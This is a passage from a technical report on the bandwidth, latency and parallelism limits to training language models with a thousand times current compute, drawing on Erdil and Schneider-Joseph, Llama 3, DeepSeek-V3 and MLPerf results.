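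For a fixed number of chips, using more copies of the model and fewer pipeline stages shrinks the bubble. Narayanan and colleagues therefore advise using only enough model parallelism to fit the model in memory, and using the remaining chips for data parallelism. A run with a thousand times the compute could follow that advice only until there was too little text to divide among the copies.

### Layers have to run in order

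Pipelining lets chips process more text per second, but it doesn't reduce the time a single microbatch takes to go through the model. Layer 50 can't start on a token until layer 49 has finished with it. Every training step includes at least one full forward pass and one full backward pass.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated how depth grows from the models that DeepMind trained for the Chinchilla study:

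layers ≈ 3.67 × (parameters in millions)^0.27

For a model the size of Llama 3's largest, this rule gives 120 layers, close to the actual 126. It gives about 150 layers at 900 billion parameters and about 380, or 2.6 times as many, at 29 trillion, the size for a thousand times the compute. With 6.2 times as many steps under Zhang and colleagues' law, the chips have to get through 16 times as many layers in sequence in the same 90 days. If "a thousand times larger" refers to active parameters, the rule gives 6.5 times as many layers, or nearly 1,000. The minimum time needed to run a layer then becomes important.

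### Could models be wider and shallower?

The rule describes the shapes that DeepMind's researchers chose, which may not be the best ones. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say it might be only a rule of thumb. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) notes that existing theory can't show that the common practice of growing depth and width in fixed proportion is the best use of compute.

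*The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026) makes the most direct case for wider models. Fahim and Karim trained 30 models of up to about 7 billion parameters and concluded that the best depth grows as compute^0.12 and the best width as compute^0.34. In their largest comparison, a model with 32 layers reached a loss of 2.298, while a narrower one with 64 layers reached 2.417. Under their law, a model trained with a thousand times the compute should have 2.3 times as many layers, only slightly fewer than under the Chinchilla rule.

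These results are shaky because Fahim and Karim used the same peak learning rate for every shape, trained each model only once, and give two different sizes for the 64-layer model. They also argue that GPT-3, with 96 layers, far exceeds its critical depth of 23, but the same formula gives a critical depth of 19 for their own best model at the 3-billion scale, which had 40 layers.

Deep models need different settings from shallow ones, including the learning rate. *Don't be lazy* (2025) introduced CompleteP, which adjusts a model's settings as layers are added. With it, models whose width was only about ten times their number of layers still made close to the best use of compute. In Llama 3's largest model, that ratio is 130. Part of the penalty for depth in other experiments may therefore come from poor tuning.

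Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, found the opposite trend from Fahim and Karim. Across 152 model shapes, the preferred depth grew as parameters^0.46, faster than width. Their largest models had only 50 million parameters, and they don't claim a rule for large ones. Extending their fit to the size of Llama 3 would give about 2,000 layers.

Neither trend is a safe guide to a model of 29 trillion parameters. Even *DepthBench* (2026), which was designed to study depth, tests models only up to 1.6 billion parameters. If a 29-trillion-parameter model could use 150 layers instead of 380, each step would need 60% fewer layers in sequence, and the wider matrices would give tensor parallelism more to divide. The published experiments don't show how much quality the model would lose.

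## How large runs combine the methods and what efficiency they reach

Developers of the largest models combine these methods because each becomes less efficient the further they extend it. Data parallelism needs ever larger batches, tensor parallelism needs fast links, and a pipeline can't have more stages than the model has layers.

### Why a mixture moves less data

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph compare the methods by counting the words of data that all chips together receive in one training step. The table gives their formulas for a dense model with D copies, P pipeline stages per copy and T chips sharing each stage.

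| Method | Words received by the whole cluster per step | Grows roughly as |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 2 × parameters × (D − 1) | D |
| Pipeline parallelism | 2 × batch × width × (P − 1) | P |
| Tensor parallelism, two-way split | 8 × batch × layers × √(width × inner width × T) | √T |

Expert parallelism adds at most 2 × batch × width × (layers − 1) words of traffic if each token visits one expert per layer. Some of that traffic would occur without expert parallelism, because tokens must move between chips to reach the next pipeline stage.

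The number of chips is D × P × T, and the best mixture is the one with the least total traffic. Raising D by 1% adds about 1% to data-parallel traffic, and raising P by 1% adds about 1% to pipeline traffic. Raising T by 1% adds only half a percent to tensor traffic, which grows with the square root of T. At the optimum, a small percentage increase in D, P or T must add the same amount of traffic, so data traffic equals pipeline traffic, and each is half the tensor traffic. If all three kinds of traffic double, D and P double and T quadruples, which takes 16 times as many chips. The best D and P therefore grow as chips^(1/4), and the best T as chips^(1/2).

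If a developer uses a thousand times as many chips on the same model and batch, total traffic grows a thousandfold with data parallelism alone, 32-fold with two-way tensor parallelism alone, and 5.6-fold with the best mixture.

This rule applies only to very large clusters, and it leaves out much of what engineers have to consider. For the dimensions and batch size of Llama 3's largest model on 16,384 chips, the formulas give no tensor parallelism and about 100 copies of the model with 160 pipeline stages each, although the model has only 126 layers. The formulas count every word of data sent equally, whether it travels inside a server or across the data center, and they ignore the time that pipeline stages spend waiting. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph point out both the small-cluster problem and the missing constraints, but argue that extending all the methods together is generally still better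 than extending one.

### Llama 3's layout

Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 chips, which held 128 copies of the model. Each copy ran as a pipeline of 16 stages, with one eight-chip server per stage. The chips within each server used tensor parallelism, and the copies exchanged gradients.

The table estimates how much data one chip receives per step if each stage is a single block of about eight layers. The fast links inside a server carry about 500 gigabytes per second, and the network between servers carries 50.

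| Traffic | Network | Data per chip per step | Transfer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor: summed activations | Links inside the server | 226 GB | 0.45 s |
| Pipeline: activations and their gradients | Between servers | 8 GB | 0.16 s |
| Data: parameter gradients | Between servers and across the data center | 13 GB | 0.25 s |

The arithmetic for one training step takes about 6 seconds. Tensor parallelism produces more than ten times as much traffic as the other two methods combined. Sending that traffic over the slower network would take 4.5 seconds, and the chips would spend most of that time waiting. The gradient exchange is much easier to overlap with the backward pass, so Meta could send it over the longest routes. Meta's network joined chips in pods of 3,072, with full bandwidth inside a pod and a seventh of that between pods. A copy of the model needs only 128 chips and fits inside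 a pod, so only gradients have to travel between pods.

No single method would have been enough. With fully sharded data parallelism alone, each of the 16,384 chips would process about 1,000 tokens per step, an eighth of one text, and would have to receive 2.4 terabytes, which would take 49 seconds.

The pipeline is the weak point of the layout. With 16 texts per copy and a plain schedule, it would be idle 48% of the time. Meta interleaved the stages to reduce this. With eight pieces of one layer each on every chip, the idle share would fall to about 10%, but the chips would have to send more messages. Meta also gave the first and last stages one layer fewer than the others to make up for their extra work, which is why the model has 126 layers instead of 128.

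For the last part of pretraining, Meta lengthened the texts from 8,192 tokens to 131,072. It split each text across 16 groups of chips and cut the number of copies of the model from 128 to eight. Utilization fell from 41% to 38%.

### Utilization since 2021

Developers have kept utilization at around 40% or better in most published dense runs, while clusters have grown about fivefold. The table adds two large runs to those already described: PaLM, a dense model that Google trained in 2022, and Llama 4 Behemoth, a mixture-of-experts model whose training Meta reported on in April 2025.

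| Year | Run or test | Chips | Active parameters | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Megatron-LM test | 3,072 A100 | 1 trillion | 39% |
| 2022 | PaLM | 6,144 TPU v4 | 540 billion | 46% |
| 2024 | MegaScale test | 12,288 A100 | 175 billion | 55% |
| 2024 | Llama 3 | 16,384 H100 | 405 billion | 41% |
| 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800 | 37 billion | 35% |
| 2025 | Llama 4 Behemoth | 32,000 H100 | 288 billion | 39% |

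The last two rows make the runs look more efficient than they were. DeepSeek and Meta did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which the chips can process twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so DeepSeek-V3 used only about 17% of the available peak and Behemoth about 20%. The DeepSeek figure is calculated from the 6ND rule and the 2.664 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported for pretraining. Behemoth's chips each sustained 390 trillion FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic, no more than Llama 3's chips sustained in 16-bit.

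Newer chips also make high utilization harder to reach. Fernandez and colleagues trained the same model on A100s and H100s, using the best layout for each, and utilization fell from 60% to 41%. The H100 does 16-bit arithmetic more than three times as fast as the A100, but its links inside the server are only 50% faster and its links between servers are only twice as fast. The H100 cluster still trained the model faster, but it spent more of its time waiting.

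Software can recover some of the loss. In June 2026, NVIDIA reported that three months of software work had raised DeepSeek-V3 training speed on its GB300 chips from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion FLOP per second per chip, about a third of the 8-bit peak. By the 6ND rule, which leaves out attention, the reported 6,338 tokens per second per chip equal 28% of peak, compared with 17% in DeepSeek's original run.

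One of the main changes let the chips run a training step without instructions from the ordinary processor (CPU). In a mixture-of-experts model, the CPU normally can't start the next operation until it receives the number of tokens going to each expert. A delay on one server then holds up the others, and NVIDIA found that such delays build up in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. Its engineers recorded the entire step in advance so that the chips could run it on their own. Together with merging small operations into larger ones, this made training more than 8% faster. Overlapping nearly all of the expert communication with computation added 8%, and balancing the work across pipeline stages added 4%.

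### Do extra chips stop paying off?

Fernandez and colleagues made the broadest published measurements of how returns diminish. They trained Llama 2-style models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters on up to 2,048 H100s, varied the layout, and timed 50 steps of each configuration after a short warm-up. Every configuration used fully sharded data parallelism, alone or with tensor or pipeline parallelism.

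Beyond 128 chips, data parallelism alone could no longer hide its communication behind computation for the 7-billion-parameter model. Adding a little model parallelism helped, even though the model already fit in memory. On 2,048 chips, tensor parallelism raised throughput by 53%. This contradicts the older advice to use as little model parallelism as memory allows, which came from tests without full sharding. If four chips share each copy of the model, each parameter gather involves a quarter as many chips and so takes less time. The benefit disappeared when tensor or pipeline groups grew beyond the eight chips of one server.

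Fernandez and colleagues found that the returns from adding chips diminish quickly, even with good layouts. With the batch size fixed, going from 512 to 2,048 chips lowered utilization by more than 30% for both the 7-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models. They concluded that extra chips bring poor returns per unit of power or chip-time.

More recent benchmark results let us test that conclusion on newer hardware. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* is an industry-wide suite that measures how fast a system trains a model to a set quality. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that the largest entries in the latest round, published in November 2026, came from NVIDIA and Microsoft Azure and used 10,240 chips each. NVIDIA's entry on GB300s set the round's fastest time for DeepSeek-V3.

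Comparing entries for the same model shows how much additional chips speed up training. The chip-hours in the table are the number of chips multiplied by the training time, and they would stay constant as chips are added if scaling were perfect.

| Model | Round | System | Chips | Minutes | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | November 2026 | Vera Rubin | 256 | 16 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | November 2026 | Vera Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 | 71 |
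| DeepSeek-V3 | November 2026 | GB300 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 137 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | June 2026 | GB300 | 8,192 | 2.02 | 276 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | November 2025 | Blackwell | 2,560 | 18.79 | 802 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | November 2025 | Blackwell | 5,120 | 10 | 853 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | June 2026 | Blackwell (GB200) | 8,192 | 7.07 | 965 |

NVIDIA (2026) kept efficiency above 97% when it went from 256 to 1,024 chips on Vera Rubin, its newest platform. That is far better than any result in Fernandez and colleagues' experiments over a similar range. The model NVIDIA trained, DeepSeek-V3, is much larger than theirs, so each chip has more work to do, and fast links join 72 chips in each rack rather than groups of eight.

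Returns still diminish, but at larger chip counts. CoreWeave, a cloud company, set the 2.02-minute record on 8,192 GB300s. It used eight times as many chips as the 1,024-chip entry on the same hardware and finished four times as fast, an efficiency of about 50%. The comparison slightly favors the smaller entry, which came from a different submitter five months later and probably had better software. Llama 3.1 405B scaled more efficiently, at 83% between 2,560 and 8,192 chips, although newer software favored the larger entry in that comparison. Llama needs 11 times as much arithmetic per token as DeepSeek-V3, so its chips have more computation to do while data moves between them.

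Some of the extra chip-hours probably come from training on more text rather than from the network. The measured time runs until the model reaches the target quality, and a larger cluster usually needs a larger batch, which takes more text to reach the same loss. Training time alone can't separate that effect from time spent waiting.

The benchmark is also much smaller than a real run. CoreWeave's entry took 276 chip-hours, about a ten-thousandth of what DeepSeek used to train the original model, and chips rarely fail during a two-minute test. MLPerf shows that developers can coordinate about 10,000 chips efficiently for a few minutes on models of this size. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 13 million chips, more than a thousand times as many as the largest entries used, even if each chip were 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

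### Fewer bits per number

Developers can also speed up training by storing numbers less precisely. Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones doubles the speed of arithmetic. It also halves the space each number takes, so the same memory can hold twice as many and the same links can carry twice as many. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, 4-bit arithmetic is two to three times as fast as 8-bit.

Numbers stored in only a few bits can represent very few values. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format uses four bits, which leaves only eight sizes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. To cover both large and small numbers, the chips divide them into blocks and store a scale for each block. For example, with a scale of 0.01, the block 0.011, −0.023, 0.060, 0.002 becomes 1, −2, 6, 0, which stands for 0.01, −0.02, 0.06, 0. If the block also contained 0.6, the scale would have to be 0.1, and 0.011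 and −0.023 would both round to zero. Small blocks limit this damage. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 numbers with an 8-bit scale, so it needs 4.5 bits per number.

DeepSeek-V3 was one of the first very large models trained mainly with 8-bit multiplications. DeepSeek gave each group of 128 activations and each 128 × 128 block of weights its own scaling factor. The H800 adds up 8-bit products with limited precision, so DeepSeek moved the running totals to 32-bit arithmetic after every 128 terms. Attention, the router and the output layer stayed in higher precision. In comparison runs on models of about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, the 8-bit loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit loss, which DeepSeek considered within the normal variation between runs.

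Measured quality losses are larger with 4-bit training. In 2025, NVIDIA researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, with most of the matrix multiplications in NVFP4, a 4-bit format. Its training loss was less than 1% above that of an 8-bit run for most of training and about 1.5% above it at the end. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, were almost identical (62.58 against 62.62), while coding scores were slightly lower. In a smaller experiment in the same work, another 4-bit format ended about one percentage point behind NVFP4 and needed 36% more text to catch up. By that measure, the extra training needed to close the 1.5% gap could cancel a good part of the speed gained from using 4-bit numbers. Switching to 16-bit numbers for the last part of training removed most of the gap.

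The November 2025 MLPerf round was the first in which anyone used 4-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA's 4-bit entries reached the same quality target as the other entries. Those runs lasted minutes, so the 10-trillion-token experiment is better evidence of how 4-bit arithmetic performs in long training runs.

Low precision speeds up communication less than arithmetic, because developers don't send everything in fewer bits. The DeepSeek-V3 training run sent tokens to the experts in 8 bits but returned the results in 16, and it accumulated gradients in 32. If 8-bit arithmetic doubled an H100's real speed while the gradients stayed at 16 bits, each copy of the model would need 16,000 tokens instead of 8,000 to hide the gradient exchange behind computation, and a given batch could support only half as many copies.

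### Choosing a layout automatically

A developer can divide 16,384 chips among tensor, pipeline and data parallelism in 120 ways if every degree is a power of two, and in 680 ways if individual texts are also split across chips. For each layout, the developer must make further choices, including the size of the microbatches and which activations to recompute. Most combinations run out of memory or waste most of the chips' time, and testing them all on a full cluster would be very expensive.

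Automatic tools estimate the time and memory each option would need, then search for the fastest one that fits in memory. Alpa, which Lianmin Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2022, first finds the best way to split the matrices for each possible group of layers and chips. It then chooses the pipeline stages that give the shortest training step.

These searches depend on accurate estimates. Fernandez and colleagues note that Alpa and two similar tools, Galvatron and FlexFlow, had been validated by their developers on at most 64 chips. Full sharding appears to add little overhead at that size but becomes the bottleneck beyond 128 chips, so an estimate that works well on a small cluster could lead to the wrong layout on a large one. In their own study, Fernandez and colleagues timed the feasible layouts.

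### Communication software for 100,000 chips

The layout determines which chips exchange data, and a communication library carries out the exchanges. Meta found that NVIDIA's standard library worked poorly at the scale of Llama 4 and built its own version, NCCLX, for clusters of more than 100,000 chips. NCCLX replaces the slow ring algorithms and can send data straight from where it is stored. The standard library first copies the data into a separate buffer, and the copying occupies some of the processors that would otherwise do the model's arithmetic.

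Si and colleagues reported that NCCLX shortened Llama 4's training steps by up to 12%. It also made start-up faster, which matters because large runs have to restart often. Before training begins, every chip has to learn how to reach the others it will exchange data with, and on 96,000 chips NCCLX did this up to 11 times as fast as before.

Expert traffic also strains the network, because many chips may send data over the same cable or to the same popular expert at once. In the June 2026 MLPerf round, according to NVIDIA, its Ethernet switches sent each packet over the least busy path, and the receiving end put the packets back in order. When too many chips sent data to one expert, the network slowed the senders before the buffers overflowed.

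### Extending the layout a thousandfold

If "a thousand times larger" means using a thousand times Llama 3's compute in the same time, the run needs a thousand times as many chips, or 16 million. The model would have 32 times as many parameters, with width and depth each 3.2 times as large. Under Zhang and colleagues' law, the batch would be about five times as large. Under Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's rule for minimizing traffic, the run would use about 6 times as many copies of the model, 12 times as many pipeline stages and 14 times as many chips in each tensor group.

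Scaling up Llama 3's layout this way would give roughly 770 copies of the model, each split into 190 pipeline stages. The batch would contain only about 10,000 texts, or 14 per copy, so each pipeline would be idle more than 85% of the time.

Developers would have to keep the pipeline much shorter. With Llama 3's 16 stages and 16 texts per copy of the model, the batch would supply about 650 copies, and nearly 1,600 chips would share each stage. That is 22 times as many as an NVL72 rack holds, so most of the heaviest traffic would run between racks.

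## How bandwidth and latency limit the size of a training run

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modeled distributed training to estimate the size at which a run's chips start to spend much of their time waiting for data, and the size beyond which no number of chips could finish the run on time. For three-month runs on H100s, they put the first threshold at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and the second at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. A thousand times today's compute is 10²⁹ to 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which lies between the two.

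### The premises

The argument is based on a training run that must finish within three months. A developer could train a larger model over a longer run, but Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a shorter account of the same work, notes that runs rarely last more than six months because the hardware and software might become obsolete.

The amount of training data follows the Chinchilla ratio, and batch size grows only as compute^(1/6), so larger runs need more steps. Layers must run in order, and their number grows as parameters^0.27. The argument also assumes that a chip needs a minimum amount of work at a time, or it idles while data arrives from its memory or the network.

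Both limits depend on the batch size and the number of layers only through their ratio. Under these premises the two grow at similar rates, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph fix the batch size at 4 million tokens and the depth at 100 layers to simplify their hand calculations. Their full simulation lets both grow.

### The latency limit

Each layer in the simplified model has two matrix multiplications, one after the other. A training step passes through every layer twice, forward and backward, so it includes at least four multiplications per layer that have to run in sequence. (The chips can calculate the gradients of the weights separately.) If each multiplication and the communication after it take some minimum time, then

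shortest possible step = 4 × layers × delay

With 100 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, that is 3.6 milliseconds. A model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens and needs 20N/batch steps, so the largest model that can finish in time has

N = training time × batch / (80 × layers × delay)

A 90-day run lasts 7.8 million seconds, which limits the model to about 430 trillion parameters. Training it would take 2.2 billion steps and, by the 6ND rule, about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

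Half of the 9 microseconds is for matrix multiplication, which took at least 4.5 microseconds when measured on an A100 with Nvidia's standard software, however small the matrices were. The other half allows for network communication, since even a single message over InfiniBand, a common low-latency network, takes about a microsecond.

Delays this short don't matter today. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a typical multiplication on one chip took about a millisecond during the training of Falcon-180B, a 180-billion-parameter model released in 2023.

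Adding chips can't overcome the latency limit. When bandwidth is the bottleneck, a larger cluster uses its chips less efficiently but still trains faster overall. Once every operation takes the minimum time that latency allows, extra chips don't make training any faster.

### Where utilization starts to fall

The lower threshold comes from the smallest piece of work that keeps a chip busy. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate it for an eight-chip H100 server, which they treat as one large chip because the network between servers is the tightest constraint.

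Suppose each server holds a square piece of a weight matrix, as in two-way tensor parallelism, and receives a small group of tokens at a time. The network keeps up if

side of the square ≥ 4/3 × arithmetic speed / network speed

with speeds in multiply-adds and 16-bit numbers per second. For an H100 server, the side must be at least 26,400.

For each group of tokens, the server has to read the running total of each weight's gradient from memory and write it back. Each group needs at least 591 tokens for these memory transfers to keep up with the arithmetic.

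These minimums limit how many servers a training run can use. With one pipeline stage per layer, a model with 100 layers needs about 200 microbatches to keep the pipeline full, even under a zero-bubble schedule. At 591 tokens each, that is about 118,000 tokens for each copy of the model, so a batch of 4 million tokens is enough for 34 copies. A model with 13 trillion parameters can be split across about 90 servers per layer. The limit is then 34 copies × 100 layers × 90 servers per layer, or roughly 300,000 servers.

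A model twice as large could keep twice as many servers busy, but it would need four times the arithmetic in the same three months. At full speed, 300,000 servers would perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in that time, the amount a 13-trillion-parameter model needs. A larger model would need more servers than it could keep fully occupied.

The simulation made fewer simplifying assumptions and gave almost the same answer. For each compute budget, it calculated the model's shape and batch size, tested the possible ways of dividing the work, and searched for the smallest cluster that could finish in three months. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph set the threshold where utilization drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain.

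| Chip | Threshold, dense model | Threshold, mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| A100 (2020) | 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| H100 (2022) | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

The H100 has a lower threshold than the A100 because its arithmetic speed increased more than its memory and network speeds.

Latency can also reduce utilization before it makes a run impossible. The shortest possible step leaves many chips idle as the batch moves through the layers. To use the chips efficiently, a pipeline must give each stage at least two microbatches per layer of the model, and each microbatch requires six multiplications over the forward and backward passes. The step then takes at least 12 × layers × delay, three times the minimum. This cuts the size of the largest model to a third and the compute of the largest run to a ninth, about 3 × 10³⁰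 FLOP. In larger runs, latency would leave chips idle even if bandwidth were unlimited.

### Where the two thousandfold targets fall

On H100 servers, a run with a thousand times today's compute would be five to 25 times above the bandwidth threshold, which would make it inefficient but possible. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that when bandwidth is the bottleneck and the model stays the same, utilization falls roughly as the third or fourth root of the number of chips. Allowing for the larger model as well, a run of 10²⁹ FLOP would need perhaps 1.3 to 1.5 times as many chips as with perfect scaling, and a run of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP about twice as many.

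Training a model with a thousand times the active parameters, and proportionally more data, takes 10³² FLOP. This exceeds the latency limit, though not by much in time. At 3.6 milliseconds per step, training would take at least 190 days instead of 90. The 32 billion H100-equivalents the run needs are a far greater obstacle.

The latency limit applies to this second target only because the data also grows. If a developer kept the data at 18 trillion tokens, the run would have 4.5 million steps, and the minimum delays would add up to less than five hours. Adding experts raises the total number of parameters without lengthening the sequence of layers.

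### How sensitive the limits are

Because compute grows with the square of a model's size, small changes in the assumptions change the limits a lot. Doubling the batch size, halving the number of layers or doubling the training time would each quadruple both limits. The table applies the formula for the latency limit to several such changes, one at a time.

| Change to the baseline | Latency limit |
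|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Six months of training instead of three | 9 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| 50 layers instead of 100 | 9 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Llama 3's batch of 16 million tokens and 126 layers | 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Delay of 0.9 microseconds instead of 9 | 2 × 10³³ FLOP |
| 400 tokens per parameter instead of 20 | 1 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Delay of 50 microseconds | 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

Growth in batch size matters most, because a larger run can use a larger batch, which allows a still larger run. When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph replaced their 1/6 law with DeepSeek's, under which the batch grows about as compute^(1/3), the bandwidth threshold in the simulation rose from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. They consider that rather optimistic. Under the same law, their formula puts the latency limit at up to 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP. A run of that size would use more energy than the world now consumes in a year.

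Zhang and colleagues' law, in which batch size grows with roughly the square root of the data, lies between these two. Epoch AI reports that the threshold under this law is about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The law has better experimental support than the 1/6 law, so 3 × 10³⁰ is a better central estimate for H100 clusters than the paper's headline figure, though it is still a long extrapolation.

Both limits would be lower for many current models, which train on more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio of about 20. More tokens per parameter means a smaller model and more steps. The limits are inversely proportional to tokens per parameter, so DeepSeek-V3's ratio of 400 would lower them 20-fold. The extra data would also allow a larger batch, which would recover roughly a factor of four under Zhang and colleagues' law.

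A developer could also train a model on fewer than 20 tokens per parameter. That would reduce the number of steps, but Epoch AI doesn't consider it a plausible way past the limit, because the model would learn less from the same compute.

Wider and shallower models would raise the limits without requiring a larger batch. If the number of layers stayed at 100 while the batch grew under the 1/6 law, the latency limit from the formula would be about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Published experiments on model shape don't settle whether wider and shallower models would perform worse.

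It is less clear how these limits apply to mixture-of-experts models. Each expert processes only part of the batch, so if the batch size stays the same, the formula divides both limits by the sparsity factor, the ratio of total experts to those each token uses. Increasing the batch size with the square root of that factor would exactly cancel this reduction. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume this growth rate in their simulation without solid evidence for it. If the batch size could grow faster, sparsity would permit larger runs.

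### Faster networks and shorter delays

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also tested how much hardware improvements would help. The table gives the point at which utilization falls below their 80% mark for H100s with hypothetical improvements. NVLink is Nvidia's fast connection between the chips in a server.

| Hardware | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| H100 servers as sold | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
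| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| NVLink speed across the whole cluster | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP | 1 × 10³² FLOP |
| Unlimited network speed and ten times shorter delays | 9 × 10³¹ FLOP | 6 × 10³² FLOP |

Adding bandwidth helps only until latency becomes the bottleneck, and reducing latency helps little before then. Improving both raises the threshold for dense models 2,500-fold.

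Engineers may not be able to cut latency by much more than tenfold with anything like current technology. A tenfold cut would reduce the delay to 0.9 microseconds, only several times longer than a chip takes to fetch data from its own memory. Epoch AI reported that latency had improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance.

Google says its new Virgo network can lower latency for its inference chip by 40% compared with the previous generation when there is no other traffic, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*. If the network causes half of the 9 microseconds, a 40% cut would reduce the total to 7.2 microseconds and raise the latency limit by a factor of about 1.6.

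The starting value of 9 microseconds may itself be too low, because it is based on the assumption that an all-reduce takes no longer when more chips take part. In a separate study of whether scaling can continue to 2030, Epoch AI used a standard tree-shaped network, in which doubling the number of servers adds 10 microseconds. An all-reduce among 16 servers then takes about 50 microseconds.

That study still put the latency limit between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP, a range that includes the paper's estimate of 2 × 10³¹. But it assumed runs of up to nine months and started from batches of 60 million tokens. Because these assumptions offset the longer delays, the similar totals only weakly confirm the paper's estimate. A developer with 50-microsecond delays who kept the paper's smaller batch and shorter deadline would reach the limit at about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, close to the size of a thousandfold run.

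More direct connections between servers could remove the growth in delay, though they would complicate the network. Larger servers would also help, because more of the chips that exchange activations would share fast links.

### Redoing the calculation for 72-chip racks

Treating a whole NVL72 rack as one large chip, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph did with an eight-chip server, gives a rough estimate of how far the bandwidth threshold has moved. The rack results below are new calculations that use their paper's formula and keep its 4-million-token batch, 100 layers and three-month deadline.

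In the formula, the threshold is proportional to

chips per node² × network speed⁴ × memory speed² / arithmetic speed⁴

with all speeds measured per chip. A node is a server or rack treated as one chip. Doubling the number of chips in a node raises the threshold fourfold, and doubling the speed of the network between nodes raises it 16-fold. Doubling the chips' arithmetic speed lowers it 16-fold, because faster chips need data sooner.

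NVIDIA lists the GB200 NVL72 rack at 360 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, with memory that moves 576 terabytes per second. The arithmetic figure applies only to matrices in which the chip can skip half of the numbers. For other matrices the rate is half as high, 180 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which agrees with the 2.5 × 10¹⁵ that the research firm SemiAnalysis gives for each of the rack's 72 chips.

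SemiAnalysis also lists one network card of 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second for each chip, the same as for the H100. But *Inside Prometheus*, by Meta's engineers (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), describes GB200 systems with two such cards per chip, or 800 gigabits per second. For Vera Rubin, NVIDIA lists about 1,800 gigabits per second per chip in each direction.

| Node | Chips | Network per chip | Smallest side of weight piece | Smallest group of tokens | Bandwidth threshold |
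|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 400 Gb/s | 26,400 | 591 | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 400 Gb/s | 66,700 | 625 | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| GB200 NVL72 (Meta) | 72 | 800 Gb/s | 33,300 | 625 | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 1,800 Gb/s | 23,700 | 411 | 8 × 10³¹ FLOP |

Moving from an H100 server to a GB200 rack with the same network speed per chip raises the threshold about 11-fold. Connecting nine times as many chips with fast links multiplies the threshold by 81, and faster memory multiplies it by almost six, but using chips that calculate 2.5 times as fast divides it by 41.

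With 400 gigabits per second, a thousandfold run would range from about the bandwidth threshold to somewhat above it. With Meta's 800, it would be comfortably below the threshold. Latency also starts to cut utilization at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, the bandwidth threshold for Meta's racks, so more bandwidth wouldn't extend efficient training much further at this batch size. Vera Rubin's bandwidth threshold is well above that size, so latency would be the first constraint.

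The calculation assumes that NVLink is fast enough not to limit training inside the rack. This is barely true in Meta's racks, where each chip's piece of the weights has a side of about 3,900 and the minimum is about 3,700. In a Vera Rubin rack, the pieces are too small. Accounting for this lowers the rack's threshold to about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, which is still above the point where latency becomes the limit.

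Number formats can undo much of the gain. Vera Rubin is more than four times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. If developers used 8-bit arithmetic but still sent and stored 16-bit numbers, the threshold would fall to about 10²⁹ FLOP. The chips couldn't reach their full 8-bit speed, though the run would be no slower than in 16-bit arithmetic. If developers also sent and stored all the numbers in 8 bits, the threshold would be around 10³¹ FLOP.

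The fourth power also makes the results very sensitive to the specifications. A network that delivers 20% less than its rated speed would lower the threshold by more than half, while chips that fall 20% short of their peak arithmetic rate would more than double it. These estimates are accurate to perhaps an order of magnitude, but hardware already in use has clearly moved the bandwidth threshold much closer to a thousandfold run, and possibly past it.

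Erdil and Schneider-Joseph partly anticipated this. They calculated that an H100 SuperPOD with NVLink connecting many servers could already train efficiently up to the point where latency becomes the constraint. So even then, the 2 × 10²⁸ threshold applied only to clusters with ordinary network links between eight-chip servers.

### The size of fast-linked groups

Nvidia's scale-up domain has stayed at 72 chips since the GB200 rack. Nvidia's specifications for the GB300 rack and for Vera Rubin both list that number.

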